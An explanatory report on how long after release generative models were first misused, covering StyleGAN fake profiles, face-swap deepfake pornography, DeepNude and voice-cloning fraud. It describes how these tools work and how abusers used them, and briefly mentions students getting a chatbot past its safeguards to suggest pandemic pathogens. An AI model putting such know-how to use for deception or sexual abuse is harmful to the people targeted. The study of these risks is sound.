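# How Long After Release Do Misuses of Generative Models First Appear?

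## What counts as a release, a misuse and a first appearance?

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, audio, video or code resembling the examples it was trained on. People have used such programs to put strangers' faces into pornography and to imitate a relative's voice on the telephone. Some time usually passes between a model's release and the first known misuse of this kind. The length of that delay matters to a developer who releases a model in steps, watching for harm before taking the next one, because the developer has to decide how long a period without known harm must last to count as evidence. Governments face a version of the same problem, since rules written early may be ineffective but waiting leaves people exposed in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma".

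The interval runs from a model's release to the first appearance of a misuse, and most models have several possible dates for each. Two careful people could measure the same case and get intervals that differ by ten months.

### Models, weights and fine-tuning

Most current generative models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called its weight. An algorithm trains the network by repeatedly comparing its output with examples and adjusting the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. The resulting file of weights is effectively the model, because anyone with a copy, a short program to run it and adequate hardware can generate whatever the developer can. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the file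 costs almost nothing, so arguments about release are mostly about who gets the weights.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, to specialise it or change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, and someone else might use the same procedure to undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing than the original training. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how DreamBooth, a method that came out in September 2022, could adapt an image generator to one particular person from three to five photographs. Fine-tuning makes misuse harder to date, because the model an abuser runs may be a version of the released one that was altered by people unknown to the developer.

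### Open release and hosted release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model, from most closed to most open: no access outside the company, release in stages, access through a website, access through a programming interface (which lets other software send requests to the model), downloadable weights, and public training data and code as well as weights. For dating misuse, the distinction that matters is whether the weights have left the developer's computers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction, defining a model as open if its weights are widely available, whatever else the developer publishes or withholds.

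An open release is the publication of a model's weights, or of code that reproduces the model, so that anyone can run it outside the developer's control. Many developers withhold the training data and training code and attach conditions to the licence, so the common label "open source" usually overstates how open these models are. A hosted release gives access through a website or programming interface that the developer runs and can monitor.

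When something goes wrong, the operator of a hosted model can block an account, add a filter or shut the model down. After an open release, the developer can do none of this to copies already downloaded and, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, does not by default see what people do with them. Download sites can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real barrier to casual abusers, though a determined one will find another copy.

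OpenAI hosted the image generator DALL-E 2 from April 2022, made users register, blocked explicit prompts and suspended suspicious accounts. Stability AI published the weights of another image generator, Stable Diffusion, that August. It included a filter against sexual images, but according to Kamachee and colleagues, anyone who downloaded the model could trivially disable the filter.

### Misuse, demonstration and the three stages of evidence

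Misuse here means the deliberate use of a model to deceive, defraud, harass, exploit or attack someone. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) use a similar definition that excludes accidents and harm from a model's own errors, but they also count attacks on AI systems themselves, such as coaxing a chatbot past its safety rules. Such attacks count here only if someone then uses the result against a person.

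A demonstration is a test, run by researchers or journalists and without a real victim, that shows a misuse is possible. Marchal and colleagues gathered 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, and their collection contains both demonstrations and misuses. Their table of tactics includes a clear misuse, robocalls that imitated President Biden in an apparent attempt to keep New Hampshire voters from the polls. It also includes researchers who used the language model GPT-3 to send mass emails to state legislators. This looks like an experiment by Kreps and Kriner, who wrote to 7,132 US state legislators to see whether machine-written letters drew fewer replies than human ones (they did, by a few per cent). The case is borderline because the legislators did not know what they were answering. But the senders were measuring a danger, so the date of their emails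 should not count as the date of a first misuse.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts such evidence into three stages for a system X and a malicious use Y. Plausibility is whether X can do Y at all, even once. It is usually tested by red-teaming, in which testers play the part of an attacker. Performance is how well, how reliably and how cheaply X does Y, and whether it beats the tools that criminals already have. Researchers study this with benchmarks, experiments and cost models, and Goldstein and Sastry place the letters to legislators here. Observed use is whether people actually use X for Y in the world. The evidence comes from developers who monitor their own services, from journalists and other investigators, and from incident databases.

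Evidence from one stage is a poor substitute for evidence from another. In 2023, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The exercise drew attention from policymakers and the press. It showed that such misuse was plausible, but it did not compare the chatbot with an ordinary search engine. Later studies that made this comparison produced what Goldstein and Sastry call "a messier picture of the threat".

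A forecast can also be right about what a technology can do but wrong about how people will use it. Goldstein and Sastry recall that US government analysts in the 1980s worried that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks. The analysts were right to expect misuse, but it came from criminals, who used encryption to hide what they were doing.

The lags in the case histories measure only the time to the first observed use. Goldstein and Sastry break observed use down into application (what people do with the system), actor (who does it) and frequency. A well-documented first case establishes the application, and perhaps the actor, for one event. It shows almost nothing about frequency, since a single fraud in November could be followed by a thousand more in December or by none.

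A first case also does not establish the marginal risk, meaning the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Misuse could appear soon after a release whether that risk is high or low. People were making fake intimate pictures with Photoshop long before anyone published an image generator, but Kapoor and colleagues judged in early 2024 that open models had made that abuse considerably worse. They rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities as low at the time.

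### Where the clock starts and where it stops

A paper is often the first thing published about a model. It lets skilled readers rebuild the model if they have the data, the computers and some months to do it. Downloadable weights remove most of that work, and a simple application removes nearly all the rest.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the difference between a model that is available and one that is accessible. According to the paper, running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open language model from Meta, on one's own machines takes at least eight specialised chips at roughly $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of the servers. Renting computers lowers the initial cost but still requires some skill. The paper notes that a good interface reduces the skill needed for everyone, including malicious people with little computer literacy. One would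 therefore expect specialists to begin misusing a model soon after the weights appear, and other people to follow once somebody has built an application.

Stable Diffusion seems to fit that expectation. Kamachee and colleagues report that its early abusers mostly made sexual images of celebrities. DreamBooth came out a month after the model's weights, and other developers then built dozens of "nudifier" applications that need no technical knowledge. These tools made it possible to target private individuals with only a few photographs from a social media page. The lag between the model's release and its first misuse is therefore different for celebrities and private individuals.

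A staged release adds even more possible starting dates. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. If a spammer first used GPT-2 a year after the smallest version came out, that would also be three months after the largest came out.

The stopping date is just as hard to define. The earliest candidate is the date when potential misusers first talk about AI. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the underground forum Dread, found the first AI-related terms in posts from April 2018. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. The study counted 83 mentions of AI in the 58 months before that date and 1,019 in the 35 months after it. This roughly twentyfold rise in the monthly rate is good evidence that ChatGPT interested people in the fraud trade. But using the first mention as the stopping date would give ChatGPT a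 meaningless lag of minus four and a half years, because someone mentioned machine learning in 2018. A post about a tool also doesn't show that anyone has committed fraud with it.

The first demonstration and the first real victim come after talk of a misuse, in either order. Many people mean use at scale when they ask how soon a model "was misused", but there is no agreed number of cases that counts as scale. The date of the public report is the easiest to find, but it depends on when a victim, a journalist or a company noticed the misuse. It therefore includes a detection delay, the time from the act to its public report, which can be long.

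### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory publishes a paper about a voice-cloning model on 1 March and puts the weights online on 1 June. On 1 July a journalist clones a colleague's voice, with permission, and fools the colleague's bank. On 1 September a small company launches an application that makes the cloning easy. On 1 November a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a man's daughter and persuades him to send money, and a newspaper reports the fraud on 1 February of the following year. The release could be dated to the paper, the weights or the application, and the first misuse to the journalist's test, the fraud or the newspaper report, so there are nine possible lags.

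| Clock starts | Stops at demonstration (1 July) | Stops at first fraud (1 November) | Stops at press report (1 February) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper (1 March) | 4 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| Weights (1 June) | 1 month | 5 months | 8 months |
| Application (1 September) | −2 months | 2 months | 5 months |

Excluding the negative entry, the interval ranges from one to eleven months, depending on which events mark its start and end. People with different views could therefore each cite an accurate figure. A critic of open release could cite the one month from weights to demonstration and call the danger immediate, while a defender could cite the eleven months from paper to report. Someone who thinks ordinary criminals wait for convenient tools could cite the two months from application to fraud.

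### The convention

From here on, "lag" on its own means the time from the day the weights or code became downloadable to the day of the first documented misuse. In the invented example, that is five months. The first documented misuse is the earliest real misuse for which a public source gives a date and evidence that a generative model was involved. I measure from the download date because there is usually a public record of it and because a developer cannot undo that step. For a model that its developer only ever hosted, the lag starts when outsiders first got access. I also report other ways of measuring the lag where they would change the answer.

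The first documented misuse may not be the first misuse, because an earlier one may have gone unnoticed. Marchal and colleagues warn that covert operations are especially likely to be missing from media reports. If the date and attribution are correct, the true lag can be shorter than the documented lag but not longer.

Some lags are negative because the misuse came before the open release. This can happen when somebody abuses a hosted model before the developer publishes the weights, or when the weights leak. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion only as a hosted model, and Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days later, before the company had published them. After a leak, the lag still runs from the official publication, with the date of the leak beside it. If the weights in the invented example had leaked on 20 May and a fraudster had used them on 25 May, the lag would be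 minus seven days from the official release and plus five from the leak.

If a developer never published the weights to everyone, the lag can only be measured from the leak. This includes models released only to approved applicants, because such restrictions are hard to enforce, as Kapoor and colleagues note of Meta's language model LLaMA in March 2023. If the first misuse came before the release, the lag is negative and the release cannot have caused that misuse, though it may have caused many later ones.

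Many sources date events only to the month, or less precisely. A lag based on such dates is best given as a range. Its lower end is the time from the latest possible release date to the earliest possible misuse, and its upper end is the time from the earliest possible release date to the latest possible misuse. For weights released on 1 June and a fraud dated only to November, the range is 153 to 182 days. If the release is also dated only to June, the lower end drops to 124 days and the upper end stays the same.

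Sometimes the only date available is that of a news report. This gives only a maximum lag, because the misuse could have happened at any time before publication. For a release with no recorded misuse, only a minimum lag is known. Vague wording can't be turned into a precise figure. For example, Kamachee and colleagues write that communities devoted to non-consensual images formed "within months" of Stable Diffusion's release, which is too vague to give the lag in weeks.

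## How soon were face generators and face-swapping tools misused?

In February 2019 the chip company NVIDIA published StyleGAN, a program that makes realistic portraits of people who do not exist. About a month later, somebody was very probably using a portrait of this kind to deceive people on LinkedIn. Face-swapping software, which puts a real person's face on someone else's body, was misused almost from the start, since its first known user made fake pornography. For DeepNude, a 2019 application that produced fake nude pictures of women, the lag depends on whether it is measured from the release of the application or from that of the older technique behind it.

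### How the software works

StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is generated or a real photograph. After each round, the training algorithm adjusts the discriminator's weights to reduce its mistakes and the generator's weights to increase them. The first images are noise, but over many rounds they come to resemble the photographs so closely that the discriminator can do little better than guess. After training, only the generator is needed, and each new list of numbers gives a new face. According to Synced's *NVIDIA Open-Sources Hyper-Realistic Face Generator StyleGAN* (2019), NVIDIA's training set contained 70,000 photographs of faces. These were all cropped and aligned in the same way, so the eyes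 sit in nearly the same place in every generated portrait, which later helped researchers find these portraits.

Face-swapping software has to keep one person's expression and head position while changing whose face it is. The usual design uses one network, the encoder, to compress pictures of both people into short lists of numbers, and two more networks, the decoders, to rebuild faces from those lists. One decoder learns only from pictures of person A and the other only from pictures of person B. Because both people's pictures pass through the same encoder, the numbers come to describe what the faces have in common, such as the angle of the head or an open mouth. To make a fake, the software encodes A's face in each frame of a video, rebuilds it with B's decoder and blends the result back into the frame, so that B's face appears on A's body with A's expression. Giles, Hartmann and Mustaffa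 (2019), in *The Role of Deepfakes in Malign Influence Campaigns*, describe all deepfakes as the output of GANs, but this design works without the discriminator that a GAN requires.

### From the StyleGAN paper to the first fake profiles

NVIDIA's researchers submitted their StyleGAN paper on 12 December 2018, according to a listing on the research blog beSpacific. Neurohive's *The StyleGAN Code Released* notes that the company had not yet released the code at that point. On Saturday 9 February 2019, Synced reported that NVIDIA was releasing it "this week", which puts the release between 4 and 9 February.

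The release included a finished model as well as the code, so users could skip training, which NVIDIA estimated would take five weeks at full resolution on one of its high-end processors, or one week on eight. They needed only a good graphics card and some familiarity with programming. By 19 February they needed neither, because a website called ThisPersonDoesNotExist showed a new StyleGAN face each time a visitor refreshed the page. PetaPixel's *This Website Generates AI Portraits of People Who Don’t Exist* (2019) reported that the site's maker wanted to "raise some public awareness for this technology".

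In early March, a LinkedIn user calling herself Katie Jones began inviting people to connect. She claimed to be a Russia and Eurasia fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. Most of those who accepted were in the United States and worked on Russia. Her 52 connections included a deputy assistant secretary of state, a senior aide to a senator and an economist being considered for the Federal Reserve's board. Satter (2019), in *Experts*, exposed the profile for the Associated Press on 13 June, and it disappeared from LinkedIn shortly after he asked the company about it.

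If "early March" means the first ten days of the month, the profile was first used 20 to 34 days after the code was released and 79 to 88 days after the paper. The Associated Press story appeared 124 to 129 days after the code was released.

Giles and colleagues suggest that Jones may be the first publicly documented case of a machine-generated human image in a "malign influence campaign", but another fake profile became public earlier. In *Network Heuristics*, Caulfield (2019) wrote on 28 March about "Maisy Kinsley", a supposed journalist with a machine-generated portrait who was following investors betting against Tesla. Several of these investors accused the account of trying to extract personal information, according to *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019). Kinsley claimed to work for Bloomberg, which said it employed nobody of that name.

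Ajder and colleagues date the Kinsley accounts only to March, so their lag is between 20 and 52 days, and either the Kinsley or the Jones profile could have come first. Kinsley is the clearer misuse because the investors describe what the account's operator wanted from them. More than 40 of Jones's connections spoke to Satter, and according to Giles and colleagues, none admitted to receiving a direct message from her. Whoever made the Jones profile may have been preparing to send malicious software, mapping who knew whom, testing whether such a profile would work, or playing a joke. The profile still counts as deception, since people accepted its invitations on the basis of a false identity, but there is no evidence of further harm.

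On 12 June, the day before Satter's story came out, a speaker at a Riga conference introduced the idea of GAN portraits and asked whether someone could use fake faces for "nefarious purposes". By then the Jones profile was about three months old, and Caulfield's post about Kinsley had been online for eleven weeks.

### How sure were the experts about Katie Jones?

The identity was certainly false. CSIS told Satter that no Katie Jones worked there, and the University of Michigan could not find the degrees she listed. The evidence that her picture was synthetic is weaker, because it rests mainly on experts' visual inspection. Mario Klingemann, an artist who said he had reviewed tens of thousands of generated portraits, was "convinced that it's a fake face". Hao Li, who directed a graphics laboratory at the University of Southern California, said he would "bet money on it", pointing to inconsistencies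 around the eyes, a glow around the hair and smudges on the left cheek. Satter wrote only that the picture "appeared" to come from a computer program.

Caulfield's post warns that people who already know a profile is fake will find flaws in all of it, including the ordinary parts. One of Kinsley's LinkedIn contacts, a dog photographer named Shepard who made paper hats, seemed obviously invented, but both he and the hats were real. Caulfield used to tell students that a genuine website was fake and ask them how they could tell. They found dozens of signs, and some refused to believe him when he told them it was real. This is a reason for some caution about Klingemann and Li's examination of the Jones photograph, because they presumably knew the profile was under suspicion.

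A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture on the web, slightly supports their view. In Malwarebytes' *Deepfakes and LinkedIn*, Munira Mustaffa, an analyst who investigated the profile and later co-wrote the paper with Giles, said that a search for the photograph had found nothing. A generated face would give that result, but so would an unpublished photograph of a real woman. Since two specialists were confident that the face was generated and no original was found, the picture was very probably synthetic.

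It is less certain that StyleGAN made the picture. The experts identified it as GAN-generated, and researchers had been building GANs since 2014. StyleGAN is the most likely source because the profile appeared within weeks of StyleGAN's release, when a public website was already offering faces generated by it. If the profile's maker used an older program, the time between release and misuse would be longer.

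It is also unclear how much the synthetic face helped. The economist, Paul Winfree, told Satter that he accepted every request. Giles and colleagues quote a US Army officer who gave a different reason: "I clicked on the link because she was hot." A stolen photograph of an attractive stranger would have worked on both men. The main advantage of a generated face is that a suspicious person can't trace it to someone real. But Keir Giles, the Russia specialist who first flagged the profile, became suspicious because he had never heard of a supposed colleague in his own field, and he was not reassured when the image search failed.

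### The network that Facebook removed in December 2019

On 20 December 2019, Facebook removed a network that promoted The BL, a US-based media outlet. Facebook linked the network to Epoch Media Group, the organisation behind the newspaper *The Epoch Times*, and to people in Vietnam working on its behalf. Many of the accounts posed as Americans and spread political content, much of it supporting President Trump. *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US* (Gleicher, 2019) lists 610 Facebook accounts, 89 pages, 156 groups and 72 Instagram accounts, 927 in total. About 55 million accounts, most of them outside the United States, followed at least one of the pages.

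The network used far fewer than 927 synthetic faces. Gleicher, then Facebook's head of security policy, wrote that "some" of the accounts used AI-generated profile photos. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the analysis firm Graphika had access to part of the network before the removal, and DFRLab (2019) put the number of accounts with such photos in the "dozens". According to Wired's *Facebook Removes Accounts With AI-Generated Profile Photos* (2019), the researchers identified 18 images as likely GAN output. Specialists at the University Federico II of Naples were 99.9 per cent certain about one of these, a much more definite judgement than anyone gave on Katie Jones. Some of the other fake accounts used pictures taken from elsewhere online, occasionally of a person of the wrong sex for the name.

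The two organisations knew of no earlier large-scale use of fake faces. If a few dozen accounts count as large-scale use, the lag from the release of StyleGAN's code to such use is at most 314 to 319 days (about ten and a half months). This is a maximum because it is measured to the date the accounts were removed, and they had been active before then. On 12 November, Snopes' *How a Pro-Trump Network Is Building a Fake Empire on Facebook* (2019) had reported hundreds of fake accounts. According to Snopes (2020), Facebook later said it had known about the network since July. If the network was already using synthetic faces in July, the lag is between 142 and 177 days. But Facebook could have known about the network before its operators added the faces.

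| Event | Date | Days after StyleGAN's code release |
|---|---|---|
| Paper submitted | 12 December 2018 | −59 to −54 |
| ThisPersonDoesNotExist online | by 19 February 2019 | at most 15 |
| Katie Jones starts making contacts | early March 2019 | 20 to 34 |
| Maisy Kinsley accounts active | March 2019, by the 28th | 20 to 52 |
| Associated Press exposes Jones | 13 June 2019 | 124 to 129 |
| Facebook removes the BL network | 20 December 2019 | 314 to 319 |

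### What researchers found when they went looking

People discovered these early cases because they became suspicious of a particular profile or network. Two later studies searched systematically for generated faces and found that they were used for more mundane purposes.

*This salesperson does not exist* (Goldstein and DiResta, 2022) describes a search that began when one of the researchers received a sales pitch on LinkedIn on 13 December 2021. The sender, "Keenan Ramsey", claimed to work for the communications company RingCentral. Her portrait showed only one earring, and some of her hair faded into the background. The researchers found the same face on a website that sells AI-generated portraits. A real RingCentral employee followed up a few days later, so the fake saleswoman was part of an actual sales operation, whether or not the company knew it.

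Starting from Ramsey's profile, Goldstein and DiResta followed LinkedIn's suggestions of similar profiles and looked through the staff pages of the companies these led to. They also searched the web for firms that advertised AI-generated salespeople. They stopped at 1,003 profiles, which together listed more than 63 current employers. The profiles were used to find potential customers, who could then be passed to human sales staff. They were made to look genuine with invented careers and degrees (53 listed New York University) and "likes" on more than 60,000 different posts.

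The researchers had picked out the portraits by eye, so they asked Sensity, a company that detects GAN images, to check them. Sensity ran its model on 975 of the pictures, because 28 accounts had disappeared before the researchers could archive them. The model gave 968 of these a probability above 90 per cent of being GAN-generated, and 900 a probability above 99.9 per cent. It attributed most to StyleGAN2, a successor to the original program. Goldstein and DiResta could not audit the model, but its results make it unlikely that they had mistaken many real people for fakes. The total of 1,003 still can't be used to estimate how common such profiles were on LinkedIn, because the researchers searched by moving from one suspicious account to the next and stopped when they had enough to prove their point.

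In *Characteristics and Prevalence of Fake Social Media Profiles with AI-generated Faces*, Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024) estimated how common generated faces were on Twitter. They collected a 1 per cent sample of all tweets from 1 June 2023, which came from 254,275 users, and downloaded the users' profile pictures where possible. They searched these for faces with the eyes in the position typical of GAN portraits, then checked the matches by eye. They estimated that between 0.021 and 0.044 per cent of users had a generated face, or roughly 53 to 112 users in the sample and about 10,000 accounts active on Twitter each day.

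This estimate is a lower bound because the method is designed to avoid false alarms rather than find every fake, and it can miss faces from generators other than GANs. The second weakness has grown with time. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* reports that newer image tools have overtaken GANs as a source of fake profile pictures. The sample also includes only accounts that tweeted on one particular day, so it over-represents frequent users and leaves out accounts that only read or follow.

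Yang and colleagues also assembled 1,420 accounts with generated faces, starting from examples that they or another Twitter user had spotted. The largest group, of 1,066, reposted messages from the same set of accounts, including Elon Musk, Fox News and a distributor of Japanese cartoons. The researchers could not work out why. Another 246 replied to strangers with forged screenshots of Musk's Twitter feed that directed them to scam websites. Accounts in the largest group averaged about ten followers and fifteen tweets each, and the group had little visible influence. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* likewise finds that influence operations using AI have so far reached few real people, judging by engagement figures.

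Neither study can show when these misuses began. Most of the 1,420 Twitter accounts were less than about two years old, but older ones may have been missing because Twitter regularly deletes fake accounts. The Ramsey message came two years and ten months after StyleGAN's release, so the lag for fake salespeople was at most that long. One of the firms behind the fake salespeople was openly advertising "AI-generated avatars" when the researchers found it, so the practice was probably well established by then.

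### Face-swapping software was a tool for abuse from the start

StyleGAN came from a company's research department, and other people later found dishonest uses for it. Face-swapping instead reached the public through an anonymous user of the discussion site Reddit called "deepfakes", who opened a forum of the same name on 2 November 2017. Ajder and colleagues describe the forum as dedicated to making and using software that put the faces of female celebrities into pornographic videos. The word "deepfake" comes from this user's name.

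The code was posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, around the same time as the first videos or a little later. Others then improved it and made it easier to use. Ajder and colleagues chart the popularity of the two best-maintained face-swapping projects on GitHub from December 2017. If the code was first released that month, and the first videos appeared when the forum opened, the videos came 29 to 59 days before the release. Either date could be off by some weeks, so the evidence only supports describing the lag as about zero.

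Reddit closed the forum on 7 February 2018, but other people already had the code. The earliest website devoted to deepfake pornography dates from the same month. When Ajder and colleagues searched the web in June and July 2019, they counted 14,678 deepfake videos, up from 7,964 the previous December, and 96 per cent were pornographic. Everyone shown in the videos on the five largest dedicated sites was a woman, and almost all were actresses or musicians. South Korean singers made up a quarter of them. People who lacked the skills to make a video could order one from some businesses for as little as $2.99. The count relied mostly on searches in English for the word "deepfake", so it probably missed videos that circulated privately or under another name.

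Commentators had worried more about politics. Giles and colleagues quote a writer who asked in early 2017 why nobody had yet faked a video of a politician taking a bribe, given that the technology was mature and affordable. Almost two years after the Reddit forum opened, Ajder and colleagues described two political crises involving suspected deepfakes, in Gabon and Malaysia, but forensic experts found no sign of manipulation in either case. In Gabon, soldiers attempting a coup cited the odd appearance of an apparently genuine video of the president. The lag for face-swapping is therefore near zero for sexual abuse and much longer for political deception.

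### DeepNude and the choice of starting date

DeepNude turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude picture of her in about 30 seconds. Its website opened on 23 June 2019. The free version covered the picture with a large watermark, while users who bought a $50 licence got a small label reading "fake" instead. On 27 June the journalist Samantha Cole published a critical article on the technology site Motherboard, and so many people then tried to download the program that the website failed within a day. Its creators withdrew it, saying that "the world is not ready for DeepNude".

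Ajder and colleagues cite a later sales listing in which the creators reported 545,162 visits to the site and 95,464 active users that June. No report names a victim from that first week. But the program had no other purpose, and it is very unlikely that tens of thousands of people used it only on women who had agreed. If that inference is right, misuse began within seven days of the launch.

People kept using DeepNude after it was withdrawn. Others repackaged and shared it, and two new websites offered what they said were improved versions, at prices from $1 a picture to $20 for a month of unlimited use. On 19 July the creators put DeepNude itself up for sale at $30,000, and an anonymous buyer bought it.

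DeepNude was built for abuse, so a lag of a few days is unsurprising and of little use to someone deciding whether to publish a general method. Its creators adapted "image translation", a family of techniques that learn to turn one kind of picture into another, such as a sketch into a photograph. They tuned it on pictures of women, and it did not work on men. For the researchers who published the underlying technique, the relevant lag runs from their own release to DeepNude, which is necessarily longer than a week. The exact length depends on which published code the creators started from, and Ajder and colleagues identify only the general type.

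## How soon was voice cloning misused?

The best-known early fraud attributed to voice cloning took place in March 2019, when the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to fraudsters because he thought he had heard his boss's voice on the telephone. The most natural open program to compare it with came out two to four months later, so the lag from release to misuse is negative, and it is uncertain whether any program made the voice. The evidence is better for two later releases. Users misused ElevenLabs, a hosted service, within a week of its public launch in January 2023. In 2025 Microsoft withdrew the code of VibeVoice, an open model, 11 days after publishing it because of how people were using it.

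### How a program copies a voice

Older text-to-speech programs needed hours of recordings from one speaker, and developers had to retrain them for each new voice. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) described a Google system that could imitate a new voice from about five seconds of speech, without further training. The researchers trained the system's three neural networks separately.

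The speaker encoder turns a recording into 256 numbers, called an embedding, that describe the voice and not the words. Google trained it to tell whether two recordings came from the same person, using 36 million short recordings of 18,000 people. The program scales every embedding to length 1, so multiplying two embeddings number by number and adding up the products gives a similarity score between −1 and 1. Training raises this score for two recordings of one person and lowers it for recordings of different people, so the network has to pick up lasting features such as pitch and ignore whatever changes from sentence to sentence. To describe a new voice, the program cuts the recording into overlapping pieces of 0.8 seconds, computes an embedding for each and averages them.

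The synthesiser uses the embedding and the text to predict a spectrogram, a chart of the speech's energy at each frequency over time. It was trained on recordings paired with their transcripts and embeddings, so it can produce the same words in different voices. The vocoder converts the spectrogram into a sound wave. A user can change the voice by supplying a different embedding, without changing the model's weights.

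The cloned speech sounded natural, but the likeness was imperfect. In one test, listeners rated pairs of recordings for similarity on a scale from 1 to 5. Two genuine recordings of the same person averaged 4.67, while a genuine recording paired with a clone averaged 3.28 when the speaker was new to the system. The encoder was trained only on North American accents, which made it worse at copying speakers with other accents. In the energy-company fraud, a German accent helped persuade the victim.

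### The call to the energy company

Late on a Friday afternoon, the director of a British company with a German parent took a call from a fraudster who sounded like the parent's chief executive. The caller addressed him by name and told him to pay a Hungarian supplier within the hour. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), the director recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, and he made the payment.

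The fraudsters rang again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money. Later that day they rang a third time and asked for another payment. The director refused because no reimbursement had arrived and the call came from an Austrian number. The Daily Herald's *An AI first*, a reprinted Washington Post article, quotes an email in which he said that he phoned his boss to check and that, while he was talking to the real "Johannes", the false one rang and demanded to speak to him. The €220,000 had by then gone from Hungary to Mexico and then elsewhere. The police closed their investigation, and investigators never identified a suspect.

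Almost everything known about the case comes from the company's insurer, Euler Hermes, which paid the claim in full and kept the names secret. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 30 August 2019, according to The National Interest's *Hackers Use A.I. Weapon to Impersonate CEO*. The victim had discovered the fraud on the day of the call, an unspecified Friday in March, so the public learned of it 154 to 182 days after he did.

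### Was the voice synthetic?

Nobody recorded the call, so no expert could examine it. The claim that software was involved rests on the director's memory of the voice and on the opinion of Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the insurer Euler Hermes. The director had spoken to his boss several times before, so his impression carries some weight. Kirsch believed that the fraudsters had used a commercial product, though the insurer did not know which one. He tried such a product on his own voice and found that the copy sounded real. His test shows that a cloned voice could have worked, but it is not evidence that the fraudsters used one.

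The main reason for doubt is that the fraudsters held several conversations. A text-to-speech program speaks only what somebody types, so a caller has to prepare sentences in advance or type replies while the victim waits. A short, urgent call might still work. Saurabh Shintre, a researcher at the security company Symantec, told the Washington Post that thieves had explained away delays and odd noises by claiming to be in a lift or a car. But *The Rise of Synthetic Audio Deepfakes* (2020), published by the security firm Nisos 16 months after the fraud, judged the technology not yet good enough to "mimic an entire phone call". *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Do Crime* (2023), published four years after the fraud by Recorded Future, a company that monitors criminal forums, still described real-time cloning as impossible.

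Those judgements may be too sweeping, since by mid-2019 a free program could generate speech in real time or faster. But a human mimic would explain the evidence about as well as synthetic speech. The victim was on the telephone, had a one-hour deadline, and expected the caller, who knew his name, to be his boss. Synthetic speech is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that Katie Jones's portrait was synthetic, because specialists had the portrait to examine.

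Similar frauds may have come earlier. Symantec told the BBC about three cases in which "seemingly deepfaked" voices of chief executives had tricked finance officers into transferring money (*Fake voices 'help cyber-crooks steal cash'*). *The coming deepfakes threat to businesses* (Axios, 19 July 2019) mentioned the BBC report six weeks before the energy-company story came out. Symantec published no names, dates or recordings. Axios reported that the thieves took millions of dollars from each company, but the Washington Post reported losses of that size in only one case. Symantec would not say whether the energy company was one of the three.

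Nisos did obtain a recording in a later case. An employee of a technology company received a voicemail, supposedly from the chief executive, asking for a call back to "finalize an urgent business deal". The employee was suspicious and passed it to the legal department. Nisos found that the speech was choppy, had no background noise and sounded like ordinary text-to-speech when played slightly faster. This is better evidence than anyone has offered for the 2019 frauds, but Nisos could not identify the program. It estimated it would need tens or even hundreds of recordings from the same attacker to do so.

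### Why the fraud came before the open code

Google did not publish code for its 2018 system. Corentin Jemine, a master's student at the University of Liège, rebuilt it and put his version online. In his thesis, *Real-time Voice Cloning* (2019), he wrote that he knew of no other public implementation as of May 2019. Ecosyste.ms' *Real-Time-Voice-Cloning* records that he created the online repository on 26 May, and Synced's *Clone a Voice in Five Seconds With This AI Toolbox* dates its opening to June. The earliest entry in the project's news list is from 25 June. An archived copy of the project's page, *Real-Time Voice Cloning* (2019), shows that users could download trained models by late August. To clone a voice, they then needed only a graphics card, some skill at installing software and a few seconds of the person's speech.

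| Possible starting point | Date | Days until the energy-company fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's paper on cloning from a few samples | February 2018 | 366 to 421 |
| Google's paper | June 2018 | 244 to 301 |
| Jemine's code | 26 May to 25 June 2019 | −116 to −58 |

If the voice was cloned, the tool was most likely a hosted commercial service, as Kirsch supposed, because that would have taken the least work. Lyrebird, a Canadian start-up, let anyone copy a voice by uploading a minute of speech. If such a service was used, the lag would be measured from the day it opened.

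The fraudsters could also have built a system from published research. Besides Google's paper, *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018), from the Chinese company Baidu, was available. It compares two methods, one that fine-tunes a model on the new speaker and one that computes an embedding, as Google's does. Fine-tuning gave slightly more natural speech but took longer. Jemine's thesis shows that one capable student could do the work, and he noted that programmers had already published versions of the separate components. Alexander Adam, a data scientist, told the BBC that training a convincing model would cost thousands of pounds. That is far less than the €220,000 stolen, but it is hard to see why criminals would take the trouble when a commercial website offered something similar.

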